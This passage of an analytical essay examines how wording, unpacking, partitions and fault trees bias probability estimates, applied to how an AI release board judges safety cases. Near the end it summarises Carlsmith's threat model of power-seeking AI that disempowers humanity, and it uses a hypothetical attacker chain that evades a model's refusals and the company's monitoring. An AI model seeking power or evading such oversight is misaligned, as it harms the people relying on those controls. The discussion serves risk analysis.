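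In their last experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a CAT scan of the head for a patient with lupus, a disease of the immune system, who had a fever and a headache. Half of the students read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other half read a list that added four serious conditions inside the skull. Of the students who saw the longer list, 32% would have ordered the scan, compared with 20% of the others.

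The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, but it is only about nine students. If each half had 74 students, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time, according to a standard two-sided test. Some students may also have learned from the longer list that lupus can affect the brain, which would be a good reason to order a scan.

### Why the totals exceed 100%

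Koehler and colleagues wanted to know what controls the size of the excess. They told 115 Stanford students and staff about students at another university who were each majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Participants learned one course that a student had taken, then judged the probability that the student had a particular major. They did this for all 16 combinations of four courses and four majors. The researchers mixed the order and varied the students' names so that participants wouldn't feel obliged to make their answers add up to 100%. But they also told participants that giving one major a 35% chance meant giving the other three a combined 65%.

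Only 7 of the 115 participants gave the four majors a total of 100% or less. The size of the total depended on the course. A separate group of 46 students had rated how closely each course was related to each major, from 0 to 10:

| Course | Average relatedness to the four majors | Total probability of the four majors |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 7.3 | 218% |
| Western Civilization | 6.5 | 196% |
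| French Literature | 2.8 | 161% |
| Modern Physics | 2.0 | 142% |

In support theory, the excess arises because people discount the residual hypothesis. Someone judging whether a student majors in psychology compares it with "not psychology". If they considered economics, political science and sociology individually, they would find a certain amount of support for each. Packed together, the three receive only a fraction of that support, which the theory calls *w*:

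s(not A) = *w* × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D))

If *w* is 1 for every major, the four judged probabilities add up to 100%. The smaller *w* is, the higher the total. Koehler and colleagues proposed that *w* falls as support for the focal hypothesis rises:

*w* = 1 − βs(A)

Here β is a positive constant that researchers estimate from the data. The idea is that people considering a strong candidate do not go through its rivals one by one. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give the example of an election. Someone judging whether a popular incumbent will win may think of reasons he could lose, such as shady business dealings, without asking why any particular challenger might win. Someone judging an obscure candidate's chances is more likely to think about each of the stronger candidates.

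The ratings for psychology show how the formula works. Its relatedness was 7.33 to statistics and 2.28 to physics, but each score is about a quarter of the total for all four majors with that course. Without any discounting, people should therefore have judged psychology to be 25% likely after the statistics course and 28% likely after the physics course. With β at 0.107, the value that best fitted the experiment, *w* is about 0.22 for statistics and 0.76 for physics, and the formula predicts 61% and 34%. Participants' average answers were 59% and 35%. The formula was much less accurate for economics after the statistics course, predicting 87% when people said 66%. Across all 16 combinations, the average error was about 6 points.

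The formula implies what Koehler and colleagues call the enhancement effect. Evidence that increases support for every hypothesis raises every judged probability, even though the possibilities cannot all become more likely at once. In another experiment, students read about Lisa, a social science major who had taken a biology course on evolution. Their estimates for the four majors totalled 138%. The total rose to 163% after they learned that she had also taken statistics and Western Civilization, subscribed to *Time* and liked to keep up with the news.

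One objection is that participants may have answered an easier question, confusing the chance that a statistics student majors in economics with the chance that an economics major takes statistics. Koehler and colleagues put the second question to another 35 students and got systematically different answers, so this confusion cannot explain the whole effect. The formula has weaker support outside the experiments on majors. In an experiment with crime suspects, the results did not clearly favour the formula over a simpler version in which *w* is constant.

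How well extra information fits the hypothesis may explain why it sometimes produces the enhancement effect and sometimes the dilution effect, in which people predict less confidently. A subscription to *Time* suits a student of any social science, whereas managing a hardware store doesn't make a man resemble most people's idea of a child abuser.

A persuasive safety case might also lead a board to give less weight to each way the model could be unsafe. The formula implies that people who begin with strong support for "this model is safe" will group the alternatives together and discount each one more heavily, though this is an extrapolation from guesses about students' majors.

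### A board's estimate

The board from the earlier example refuses release when it judges the chance of a serious misuse incident within a year to be 10% or more. Suppose the safety case describes both possibilities in packed form, and the board assigns a support of 95 to "no serious incident" and 5 to "serious incident". It then estimates the chance of an incident at 5 / (95 + 5), or 5%, and releases the model.

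Suppose the document lists three misuse routes instead of saying "serious incident", and this raises support for an incident from 5 to 12. The estimate becomes 12 / (95 + 12), or 11.2%, and the board refuses to release the model. If the document also lists the safeguards, and support for "no serious incident" rises from 95 to 130, the estimate falls to 12 / (130 + 12), or 8.5%, and the board again decides to release the model.

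| What the document lists | Support for an incident | Support for no incident | Judged probability of an incident | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 5 | 95 | 5% | Release |
| Misuse routes only | 12 | 95 | 11.2% | Refuse |
| Misuse routes and safeguards | 12 | 130 | 8.5% | Release |
| Safeguards only | 5 | 130 | 3.7% | Release |

These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured how much support a board sees for either possibility. The calculation assumes that the board already knew about all the routes and safeguards, which would make its evidence the same in every row. A developer that describes its safeguards in detail but mentions misuse in a single phrase would get the lowest estimate, and a critic who did the opposite would get the highest.

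Listing both sides does not bring the estimate back to 5%, because listing the misuse routes more than doubled support for a serious incident, while listing the safeguards raised support for no serious incident by just over a third. With the misuse routes listed, the board will release the model only if listing the safeguards raises support for "no serious incident" above 108, which a short or unconvincing list might not do.

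### Random noise as a rival explanation

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people follow the rules of probability but make random errors. In their model, a person estimates how likely an event is by recalling past episodes and counting how many include it. There is a small chance, *d*, of misreading each memory, so the person sometimes counts an episode that did not include the event or misses one that did. If the correct estimate is *p*, the average estimate will be:

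*p* + *d* − 2*dp*

Random errors do not cancel out for a rare event, because most of the memories lack the event and so most of the mistakes add to the count. With *d* at 10%, a correct estimate of 5% becomes 14% on average, and a correct estimate of 95% becomes 86%.

This produces subadditivity without any discounting. Suppose that an incident could happen in three mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 5%, so that the overall probability is 15%. With *d* at 10%, people will on average estimate 14% for each way, which adds up to 42%, but they will estimate only 22% for an incident of any kind. In general, the sum of *n* parts exceeds the estimate for the whole by (*n* − 1) × *d*, so the gap widens as the list gets longer. Two complementary possibilities still add up to 100% on average, as the 14% and 86% above do. Martin Hilbert proposed a similar explanation in 2012, in which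 noise arises both when people store information and when they retrieve it.

Costello and Watts have a point when they call their account simpler. It derives both subadditivity and binary complementarity from a single assumption, whereas Tversky and Koehler built binary complementarity into their formula. The noise model also makes a separate prediction. Even if people's estimates for "A", "B", "A and B" and "A or B" are all biased, adding the first two and subtracting the other two should give zero on average. In two experiments, Costello and Watts found averages very close to zero. The biases would be unlikely to cancel this closely if people were using rules of thumb unrelated to probability theory.

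The two accounts differ most clearly when people judge one event under two descriptions. In the basic noise model, the average estimate depends only on the event's correct probability and the error rate, so rewording should make no difference, but it did in Rottenstreich and Tversky's jury experiment. Costello and Watts could reply that some descriptions are harder to process and produce more errors. But extra errors pull estimates towards 50%, so they would lower the estimate for an event that people consider likely, whereas support theory predicts that listing the event's forms will raise it. An experiment that listed the forms of a likely event and asked for a single overall estimate would therefore be a good way to choose between the accounts.

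The actress's case is also hard to explain with the noise account. Suppose the doctors made noisy estimates and then scaled them to add up to 100%. Moving from three categories to six would lower the figure for gastroenteritis, but to cut it from 31% to 16%, *d* would have to be about 45%, close to the 50% at which the doctors would be guessing at random.

The accounts also differ on the role of evidence. With four mutually exclusive possibilities, the noise model gives a total of 100% plus twice *d*, whatever the evidence, so the total should be the same for every course. It also can't exceed 200% unless memory is less accurate than guessing. Koehler and colleagues found totals from 142% to 218%. These totals don't decisively refute the model, because Costello and Watts limit it to simple probabilities, and the chance of a major given a course is conditional.

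Noise probably inflates the total when people judge many small risks separately and add them up, but it does not explain why rewording a single event changes its estimate. Both noise and wording can affect a board's decision. With *d* at 10%, a board that should estimate the risk at 5% would on average estimate it at 14% and refuse release, even if nobody had changed the wording.

### Which estimate is nearer the truth

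For causes of death, records show that the total of 73% was much closer to the true figure than the packed estimate of 58%, though both were too low. According to LibreTexts' *Most Common Causes of Death*, heart disease caused 23.1% of US deaths in 2016, cancer 21.8% and accidents 5.9%. Suicide and homicide each accounted for less than 3%, so natural causes made up around nine deaths in ten. These figures are from more than twenty years after the experiment, but the gap is too wide for that to change which estimate was closer.

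In the heart attack case, by contrast, focusing on a single outcome made the physicians' judgements worse, because all four groups gave estimates above the frequencies in the medical literature. Consistent estimates were not necessarily accurate either. The students' 21% for dying in hospital and 78% for survival added up to almost 100%, but their 21% was further off than the physicians' 14%, which was already too high.

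Unpacking a risk mostly pushes estimates of it up, although some lists make a risk seem smaller. It therefore tends to make estimates more accurate when the packed estimate is too low and less accurate when it is too high. In studies of judgments about causes of death, people generally underestimated common causes and overestimated rare ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Listing kinds of accident would probably have made that error worse.

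A board could overestimate or underestimate the probability of a serious AI incident, and there are no long-run records to show which error is more likely. The board might overestimate it because such an incident would be rare and dramatic, like the causes of death that people overestimate. But the incident could also happen in a way that nobody on the board has imagined, in which case the packed estimate might be far too low.

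The board can check whether a list of possible failures contains anything new to it. Before reading the safety case, each member could write down the ways they think the model could cause serious harm. If the safety case lists an important route to harm that nobody wrote down, the board has good reason to raise its estimate of the risk. If the members' lists already covered every route and the estimate still rises, the cause is more likely to be salience or noise.

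### Unpacking both sides

Redelmeier and colleagues admit there is no simple way to remove the effect. They recommend that doctors break up broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, instead of weighing one specific diagnosis against an undescribed set of alternatives. For a safety case, this would mean describing the ways a year could pass without a serious incident in as much detail as the ways one could happen. The incident-free possibilities should include not only safeguards working, but also attackers not trying, preferring another tool, or getting the model's help and still failing.

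There is some evidence that naming the alternatives brings the total closer to 100%. In the experiment that included Lisa, Koehler and colleagues asked 151 students how likely it was that someone majored in, say, economics "rather than another social science". For another 31 students, the question named the other three majors. Naming them reduced the average total for the four majors from about 162% to about 143%. That removed only about a third of the excess over 100%, and the second group was small.

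Requiring the estimates to add up to 100% is not enough. The doctors judging the actress's illness had to do that, and the length of the list still changed their answers. "Equal detail" is also hard to define, because a writer can divide misuse into three routes or thirty. A regulator could fix the categories in advance, but research on fault trees and search planners suggests that the choice of categories would then matter a great deal.

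A board could also estimate the risk twice, once from a packed description and once from one that lists the ways the system could fail. Different members would need to see each version, since anyone who has read the list can't forget it. If both estimates fall on the same side of the board's threshold, the decision stands. If they fall on opposite sides, as 5% and 11.2% might, the board's judgement is too unstable to settle the question, and the board has reason to ask for more evidence.

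## Failure routes left off the list

No list of the ways a system could fail is complete, so a careful writer ends it with a line such as "all other causes". Readers tend to assign too little probability to that line. The classic evidence comes from fault trees, diagrams engineers use to trace a failure back to its possible causes.

### How a fault tree works

The failure is at the top of the tree, and each level below divides the causes more finely, down to single components. *An introduction to fault tree analysis* explains that "gates" link the levels. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above. For example, a car fails to start if the battery is flat or the tank is empty. An AND gate means that all the events below it must occur together, as when a hospital with a backup generator loses power only if the mains and the generator both fail.

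When the events are independent, their probabilities combine like this:

OR gate: 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

AND gate: *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry began to quantify accident risks after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the US nuclear regulator issued a handbook on fault trees in 1981. NASA relied on qualitative methods until it lost the space shuttle Challenger.

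Suppose misuse of an AI model could lead to a serious incident by three independent routes, with probabilities of 4%, 3% and 5%. In a fault tree, an OR gate combines these into an overall risk of 11.5%. If the engineers never think of the third route, the same formula gives 6.9%, because leaving a route off the tree amounts to giving it a probability of zero. A reader can allow for this by adding some probability for routes the tree may have left out.

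### The car that fails to start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, measured how much people allow for causes missing from a list. Their full tree of reasons a car might fail to start had seven main branches: a weak battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Most branches also listed more specific causes. People imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Some saw a pruned tree, with three of the branches removed.

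Pruning the tree doesn't change the cars, so every case that people would have put under a missing branch should move to "all other problems". For example, if people with the full tree put 40 cars under the three branches that the pruned tree omits and 6 under "all other problems", people with the pruned tree should put 46 under "all other problems".

Experienced mechanics raised that category by only about half as much as they should have. In the imaginary example, they would put 26 cars there instead of 46 and assign the other 20 to the branches still listed. People who weren't mechanics raised it by much less. Expertise helped, but people who repair cars for a living still partly overlooked causes they must have known about.

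Fischhoff and colleagues also tried changing the tree without removing anything. When they presented one branch as two, people thought the problems it covered were more important. Adding detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, made little difference. This second result is slightly at odds with a simple reading of support theory, which predicts that more explicit description increases support. Together, the results suggest that the number of main headings may matter more than the amount of text beneath them.

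The experiment compared groups of people with each other, not with garage records, so it can't show whose estimates were most accurate. Participants also divided 100 breakdowns among causes without estimating how likely the car was to break down, which is the kind of figure needed for a release decision.

### Three explanations for the missing probability

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people's estimates for "all other problems" stay too low. The first, availability, is that people don't think of causes they can't see. The second, ambiguity, is that they are unsure where a cause belongs, so someone who doesn't see an ignition branch might count a bad spark plug under "other engine problems". The third, credibility, is that readers trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, and so conclude that the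 missing causes must be rare.

To separate these, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the fault tree was and, in a separate task, had people come up with causes of the fault.

The explanations call for different remedies. A board that has forgotten a danger needs a reminder, and one that has misclassified it needs clearer definitions. Credibility is a different kind of problem, because it is reasonable to trust a competent developer to list the main dangers unless the developer was careless, had a motive to leave something out, or could not have known about it. In those cases the board needs to know how the developer made the list, and a longer list from the same developer would not help much.

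### Equal shares for every heading

A fourth explanation is partition dependence, in which people's probability judgments depend on how many categories the possibilities are divided into. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, propose that people start by giving every listed category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Psychologists call this equal starting probability an "ignorance prior" because someone who knew nothing might choose it.

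Giving every branch an equal share would produce the same pattern as the car experiment. "All other problems" would start at one seventh, or 14%, when there are seven branches, and at 25% when there are four. But a person who had given equal shares to all seven should move the three sevenths from the pruned branches to "all other problems", which would bring it to 57%, so a rise to 25% is far too small. Splitting a branch also works as the theory predicts, since one branch of seven starts at 14%, while the two branches that replace it start at 25% together, out of eight.

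The same arithmetic applies to the headings in a safety case. Consider a board that is judging where a serious incident would come from, if one happened. One document has two hazard headings and "other". Another covers the same dangers under five headings and "other". Suppose the board's knowledge, properly used, would put 30% on "other", but its members move only halfway from the starting share to that figure:

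| | Two headings and "other" | Five headings and "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting share of each category | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Starting share of the named hazards together | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Final share of "other" | 31.7% | 23.3% |

The halfway adjustment is invented, but any incomplete adjustment gives a result in the same direction. The document with five headings makes "other" look smaller, though neither document covers more dangers.

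Partition dependence could also raise the board's estimate of the overall risk. If "no serious incident" is one more category, an even split across the categories puts the chance of an incident at 75% with the shorter list and 86% with the longer one. A sensible board would move well away from both figures, but if it adjusts too little, the longer list will leave it with a higher estimate of the overall risk as well as a smaller share for "other".

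In five studies, Fox and Clemen found partition dependence for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it also affected leading experts in decision analysis. Fox and Clemen argue that the earlier explanations of the pruning results, including availability, cannot fully account for partition dependence. Those explanations could still apply to fault trees, where people could easily both forget missing causes and spread probability evenly across the listed branches.

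### A replication with 603 people

In 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed that wording can suggest a partition even without a list. People who read "Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week" tend to think of two possibilities, that it will or it won't, so they start with a share of one half. If the wording is "The hottest day next week will be Sunday", they tend to think of seven days and start with one seventh. On three questions of this kind, 49% of people who saw the many-way wording gave the matching equal share, compared with 19% of those who saw the two-way wording.

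Those samples were small. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans, after reviewers had approved their plan. Half of the participants saw only the two-way wording, and the other half saw only the many-way wording.

| Event | Starting shares (two-way, many-way) | Median answers (two-way, many-way) |
|---|---|---|
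| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50%, 14% | 23.75%, 15% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse title | 50%, 14% | 20%, 15% |
| IBM's share price rises most of 30 | 50%, 3% | 10%, 5% |
| The warmest day falls on a weekday | 50%, 71% | 60%, 71% |
| An applicant gets one of 10 job offers among 100 applicants | 50%, 10% | 70%, 50% |

For the weekday question, the many-way wording suggests a larger starting share, five days out of seven, and it produced higher answers. This shows that the wording doesn't simply make people more cautious.

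The job question most resembles a real assessment, because participants also read part of a recommendation letter that described the applicant as bright and hardworking but rather set in her ways. Even with that information, the wording moved the median by 20 points. The lacrosse result was weaker and passed only one of the two main statistical tests, and the IBM result passed neither. Most of the effects were smaller than in 2003, as Espinosa (2025) also notes in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, a recommendation based on the peer reviews.

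The replication also found no significant effect on participants' choices. They chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $50 if IBM's shares rose the most. Among those who saw the two-way wording, 21% chose the bet, compared with 24% of the others. The difference was small, statistically insignificant and in the opposite direction to the original study, where the figures were 23% and 11% with General Motors in place of IBM.

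This counts against the claim that partitions change decisions, but it is a poor test of whether a changed judgement changes the decision. The wording hadn't clearly changed the judgements about IBM. Someone who cares only about the average payout should take the bet only if the chance of winning is above 20%, and the median estimates were 10% and 5%, so most people would have had reason to take the $10 under either wording. The choices in the replication were also hypothetical, whereas some of the original participants received what they chose.

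Answering several questions in a row may also have weakened the effect. People who answered the IBM question first gave an average of 22% with the two-way wording and 14% with the many-way wording. Those who answered it later showed no such gap. Ding and Feldman concluded that any order effect was probably very small, since the evidence for it was mixed.

### Where search planners look for a missing person

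Search and rescue planners draw a search area on a map, divide it into segments, and estimate the probability that the missing person is in each one. They must also estimate the probability that the person is somewhere outside the area, in what they call the "rest of the world". Searchers usually don't look there until the planners extend the search.

In *Cognition in the woods*, Hill (2012) gave this task to 32 men at a search and rescue conference. All had formal training, and on average they had planned about 26 searches. The invented case involved a 27-year-old deer hunter missing in a Nova Scotia forest. Water surrounded most of the 29-square-kilometre search area, so there were few ways out.

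Every planner first estimated the chances that the hunter was inside and outside the area. Half of them then judged five segments of the area one by one, and the other half judged five ways in which he could have left it. Finally, all of them repeated their original estimates:

| What the planners unpacked | Outside, before | Outside, after | Inside, before | Inside, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
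| The search area | .16 | .14 | .81 | .85 |
| The ways out of it | .19 | .22 | .78 | .78 |

The changes in the two groups differed significantly but were small, and only 11 of the 32 planners became more confident in the possibility they had unpacked. Eight of those 11 came from the more experienced half of the sample. That may be chance with so few people, but it provides no evidence that experience protects planners from the effect.

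Subadditivity was far more common: 25 of the 32 gave the parts a higher total than they had first given the whole. The five ways out added up to 72% on average, though individual totals varied widely. The same planners had started with 19% for "outside", and went back to only 22% when they judged it as a whole again. A planning team that added up the routes would therefore work with more than three times the probability of a team that asked for one overall estimate. (Some search software corrects totals that don't add up, but it can't undo the change in the overall estimate.)

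The planners may have kept their second answers close to their first to be consistent, in which case the true effect of unpacking is larger than three points. Or they may have assumed that the experimenter wanted a new answer, in which case the true effect is smaller. A study in which each planner gave only one overall estimate would avoid both problems.

### How a low estimate delays a search

Hill reports that the most common reason for failing to find a lost person in reasonable time is that the person has left the search area and planners are too slow to extend it. The US Coast Guard has a similar problem at sea, known as "scenario lock". Planners update their probabilities as the search goes on, so they should eventually realize the person may be elsewhere, but a low starting estimate of that possibility delays them.

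If *q* is the probability that the person is outside, and *d* is the chance that a sweep of the whole area would find someone who is inside, then a sweep that finds nobody changes *q* to:

*q* / (1 − *d* × (1 − *q*))

Suppose each sweep has a 50% chance of finding the hunter if he is in the area, and the planners will extend the search once *q* passes 50%. If *q* starts at 19%, two empty sweeps raise it to 48%, so they sweep the area a third time. If it starts at 22%, two empty sweeps raise it to 53%, and they extend the search. The three-point difference in Hill's experiment could therefore add a sweep, but only because 48% and 53% happen to fall on either side of the threshold. If the threshold were 40%, the planners would extend the search after two sweeps from either starting point. A team that started at 5% would need five empty sweeps to pass 50%.

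Hill suggests that planners could ask "what if I'm wrong?" and unpack the rest of the world before they divide up the search area. Similar exercises have reduced overconfidence in other research. But this could make planners give up on the search area too early. The first searchers to pass a victim often miss them, and finding a small child or a person with dementia can take a nearly exhaustive search. Hill's compromise is for half the planners to unpack the area and half to unpack the ways the person could have left it. He wants studies of accuracy before anyone adopts it. These are needed because his hunter was invented and had no true location, so nobody can say whether 19% or 22% was the better estimate.

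### Safety cases built around named hazards

Applying these results to AI is an inference, but a safety case organised by hazard resembles a search plan in that the developer tests for the hazards it has named and does little or no testing for everything else. The better the tests go, the more the release decision depends on the estimate for everything else, which has the least evidence behind it. Suppose a board puts the risk from named hazards at 8% and the risk from everything else at 2%. If good test results cut the first figure to 1%, everything else makes up two thirds of the remaining 3%.

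In the earlier fault tree, omitting one route could change the board's decision. With all three routes listed, the board would put the risk at 11.5% and refuse release under its 10% rule. If the document instead left out the 5% route and ended the list with "everything else", the board might assign only half of the missing probability to that category, as the mechanics did. It would then put the risk at 9.2% and release the model.

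But the car experiment can't show that this would happen, because its answers had to account for all 100 cars. Any cars that people failed to put under "all other problems" went to another branch. A board's estimate of risk has no fixed total, so the missing probability might go to the listed hazards, which would distort the board's priorities but not change its decision, or it might be left out of the estimate altogether.

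A regulator could require a separate estimate for "everything else", along with the reasoning behind it. Breaking that category into specific failures is harder for an AI model than for a system with only a few ways to fail, because nobody has thought of some of the ways the model could fail. The developer could still describe where surprises might come from, such as abilities its tests did not cover or users combining the model with other tools.

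Past incidents might be a better starting point than the number of headings. If three of the last ten serious incidents with comparable systems had involved hazards not named in their safety cases, the board could start by attributing 30% of the risk to "everything else". Ten incidents are few, and a new model might fail in ways that earlier ones could not, but the figure would not depend on how the writer had grouped the hazards.

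## When more detail makes a risk seem smaller

"Death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" covers the same deaths as "death from a natural cause", but students in a 1999 study gave the longer description a lower probability. Support theory can't explain this, because it predicts that people will judge a description that lists examples to be at least as likely as one that doesn't. Asking separately about heart disease and cancer had raised the total probability given to natural causes, so the choice of examples seems to matter.

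### Untypical examples

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, tested this on 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States. One question described Sarah, a happy and energetic eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Separate groups judged how likely she was to hate "some types of pets", "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". A tarantula is a typical example of a pet that a child might hate, unlike a horse. Two more groups judged "some types of pets" after spending a minute memorising a list of words that included one of these two examples.

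| What the students judged | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Packed description | 56.2% |
| Typical example and "some other" | 57.3% |
| Untypical example and "some other" | 44.6% |
| Packed description, after memorising the typical example | 55.1% |
| Packed description, after memorising the untypical example | 55.0% |

Only the atypical examples in the question made a clear difference. The averages come from just seven questions, because the researchers dropped an eighth after the students did not rate its examples as expected.

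Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern, with typical examples having no effect and atypical ones lowering the estimate. They explain this by proposing that people interpret a category narrowly. Someone who reads "natural causes" already thinks of heart disease and cancer, so naming them adds little. Naming asthma and flu shifts the reader's attention from these likelier causes of death to two unlikely ones.

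An untypical example can also raise the estimate. In their later paper on varied examples, Hadjichristidis and colleagues report that Sloman's team found this when people saw strong evidence for the example. For instance, a board that reads "serious AI incident" may not think first of fraud, but members may consider it quite likely once they see it mentioned.

Perhaps people took "horses or some other types of pets" to mean an unusual set of pets. The researchers tried to prevent this by stating the alternative every time ("as opposed to loving all pets"). They also point out that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted that a list would raise a single overall estimate in three problems, but found this effect in only two. The evidence that unpacking raises estimates is much stronger when people judge each part separately and someone adds up the answers.

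Under support theory's formula, a fall from 56.2% to 44.6% means the event has lost about 37% of its support. The same loss would lower a board's estimate of a serious incident from 12% to about 8%, changing its decision from refusal to release. This is a large extrapolation from a result about children and pets, but it suggests that a developer could make misuse seem less likely by illustrating it with far-fetched examples.

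*Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) offers another reason why detail can lower an estimate. Across six studies, Redden and Frederick found that unpacking often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. A longer description is harder to process, and people seem to treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. Their result conflicts somewhat with Sloman's finding that familiar examples make no difference.

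### Judgements made with little knowledge

Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) found low estimates even without a list. They asked some people how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and others how likely it was that gasoline freezes at a lower temperature than alcohol. The two average answers added up to less than 100%. Psychologists call it superadditivity when people give the whole a higher probability than the sum of its parts. It probably happened here because people who know almost nothing about freezing points find little evidence for the possibility they are judging, and forget that they know just as little about the other.

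A board could make the same mistake about an unfamiliar technical risk. Suppose its members would estimate an 8% chance of an incident within a year if asked about incidents, but only an 85% chance of a year without one if asked about that instead. Under the 10% rule, they would approve release after the first question but refuse it after the second, because their second answer implies a 15% risk.

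### The unlikelihood effect

A safety case can also give a probability for each route to harm, so the reader only has to add them up. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, found that these extra numbers make people think the outcome is less likely.

In the first experiment, 376 people read that everyone had a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that would cause a new infection. One group read that a single kind of flea was responsible. A second group read the names of seven kinds. A third group also read the probability for each kind, such as 8% or 10%, which added up to 58%. Participants then rated the likelihood of infection on an unnumbered slider scored from 0 to 100. The average rating was 56.2 for one kind of flea and 61.1 for seven kinds, an increase that support theory predicts. When the seven kinds were listed with their probabilities, the average was only 47.9.

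The effect also appeared with good outcomes, and with only two routes to the outcome, of 46% and 40%. In one version, some people read that a constipation drug gave 70% of patients a headache by acting on one protein. Others read that it also gave another 0.001% a headache by acting on a second protein. The second group thought a headache was less likely (6.9 on a ten-point scale, against 7.5), even though the total risk they read about was higher.

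Karmarkar and Kupor believe that small probabilities prompt thoughts about why the outcome might not happen, and that people combine these thoughts by something like averaging. In another experiment, participants wrote down their thoughts while judging the risk. When they saw a probability for each route, on average 16% of their thoughts were about why the outcome was unlikely, compared with 10% when they saw only the total. People also ordered slightly less of a protective spice when they saw the risk broken down.

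### Misread numbers

Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original data and found that in most of the experiments, most participants who saw the separate probabilities still answered close to the correct total. A small group gave very low answers, which lowered the average. In the experiment where participants listed their thoughts, 77% listed none about why the outcome was unlikely. About 5% listed only such thoughts, and the effect disappeared when these participants were excluded.

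Ingendahl and colleagues suspected that the people with very low answers had misread the numbers. Someone who averages the seven flea probabilities, for example, gets about 8% instead of 58%. They repeated the flea experiment and asked 192 people to explain their answers. Those who mentioned the 58% showed no clear effect, and those who didn't mention it showed a large one. People may have made up their explanations afterwards, so the researchers also ran experiments in which they helped participants to understand the numbers. The table gives the size of the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary:

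| Scenario | Without help | With help | Type of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven fleas, total stated | 0.70 | 0.23 | Pie chart |
| Seven fleas, total stated | 0.70 | 0.00 | Practice sum |
| Vitamin deficiency with 21 routes, total not stated | 1.39 | 0.87 | Pie chart |
| Two pollens, total stated | 0.85 | 0.37 | Practice sum |

Misreading therefore explains much of the effect, and possibly all of it in the flea scenario, but it may not explain all of it in the other two. The vitamin scenario was hard to read correctly because participants had to add up 21 percentages to find the total of 96%. Only eight of those who saw the separate figures later reported that total exactly.

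The reanalysis shows that most readers are about right and a few are badly wrong, so an average drop of eight points doesn't mean that every reader becomes a little less worried. Suppose a safety case lists seven mutually exclusive routes to a serious incident, each with a probability of 2%. The total is 14%, so the board should refuse release, but a member who averages the figures will get 2% and want to approve it. If one reader in five makes this mistake, an executive deciding alone has a 20% chance of wrongly releasing the model. On a board of nine who vote independently, the chance that at least five make the mistake is only about 2%. A developer could reduce both chances by printing the total next to the list, preferably with a pie chart.

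### Risks described as a chain of steps

A document can list separate routes to harm, any of which is enough by itself, or it can describe harm as a series of steps that must all happen. For example, a malicious user may have to gain access to the model, ask for help with an attack, get past its refusals, avoid the company's monitoring, receive something useful and then carry out the attack. The probability of the whole series is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened.

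If each of the six steps has a 50% probability, the risk is 1.6% and the board releases the model, but at 70% each the risk is 11.8% and the board refuses. The decision changes when the average probability per step passes about 68%, and few people could confidently say whether a step like "avoid the company's monitoring" is above or below that.

The number of steps matters just as much. If the writer merged the six steps into three and the board still gave each one 50%, the risk would be 12.5%. A board that properly understood the merged steps would give them lower probabilities, but the research on partition dependence suggests that people don't adjust enough when a writer regroups the same possibilities. (This assumes that the board multiplies. People who read the steps as a story may find the whole chain more believable than they should.)

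### The dispute over Carlsmith's estimate

The best-known AI estimate of this kind comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns the chance of a global catastrophe by 2070, not the release of a particular model. Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

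| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand how power works and outperform people at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
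| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five would raise the result to 12%. Carlsmith reported that low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%.

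Critics of such estimates point to the "multiple stage fallacy", a term from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. They accept that multiplying the probabilities is mathematically correct, but argue that people tend to set them too low. Carlsmith himself lists three ways this could happen.

First, when people estimate the chance of each later step, they fail to imagine properly that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose that a model's refusals, the company's monitoring and its account bans each fail against 30% of attackers. Multiplying these figures gives a 2.7% chance that all three fail. But an attacker who has beaten the refusals is probably skilled. If monitoring fails against 70% of such attackers, and bans fail against 80% of those who also get past the monitoring, the chance that all three fail is 16.8%.

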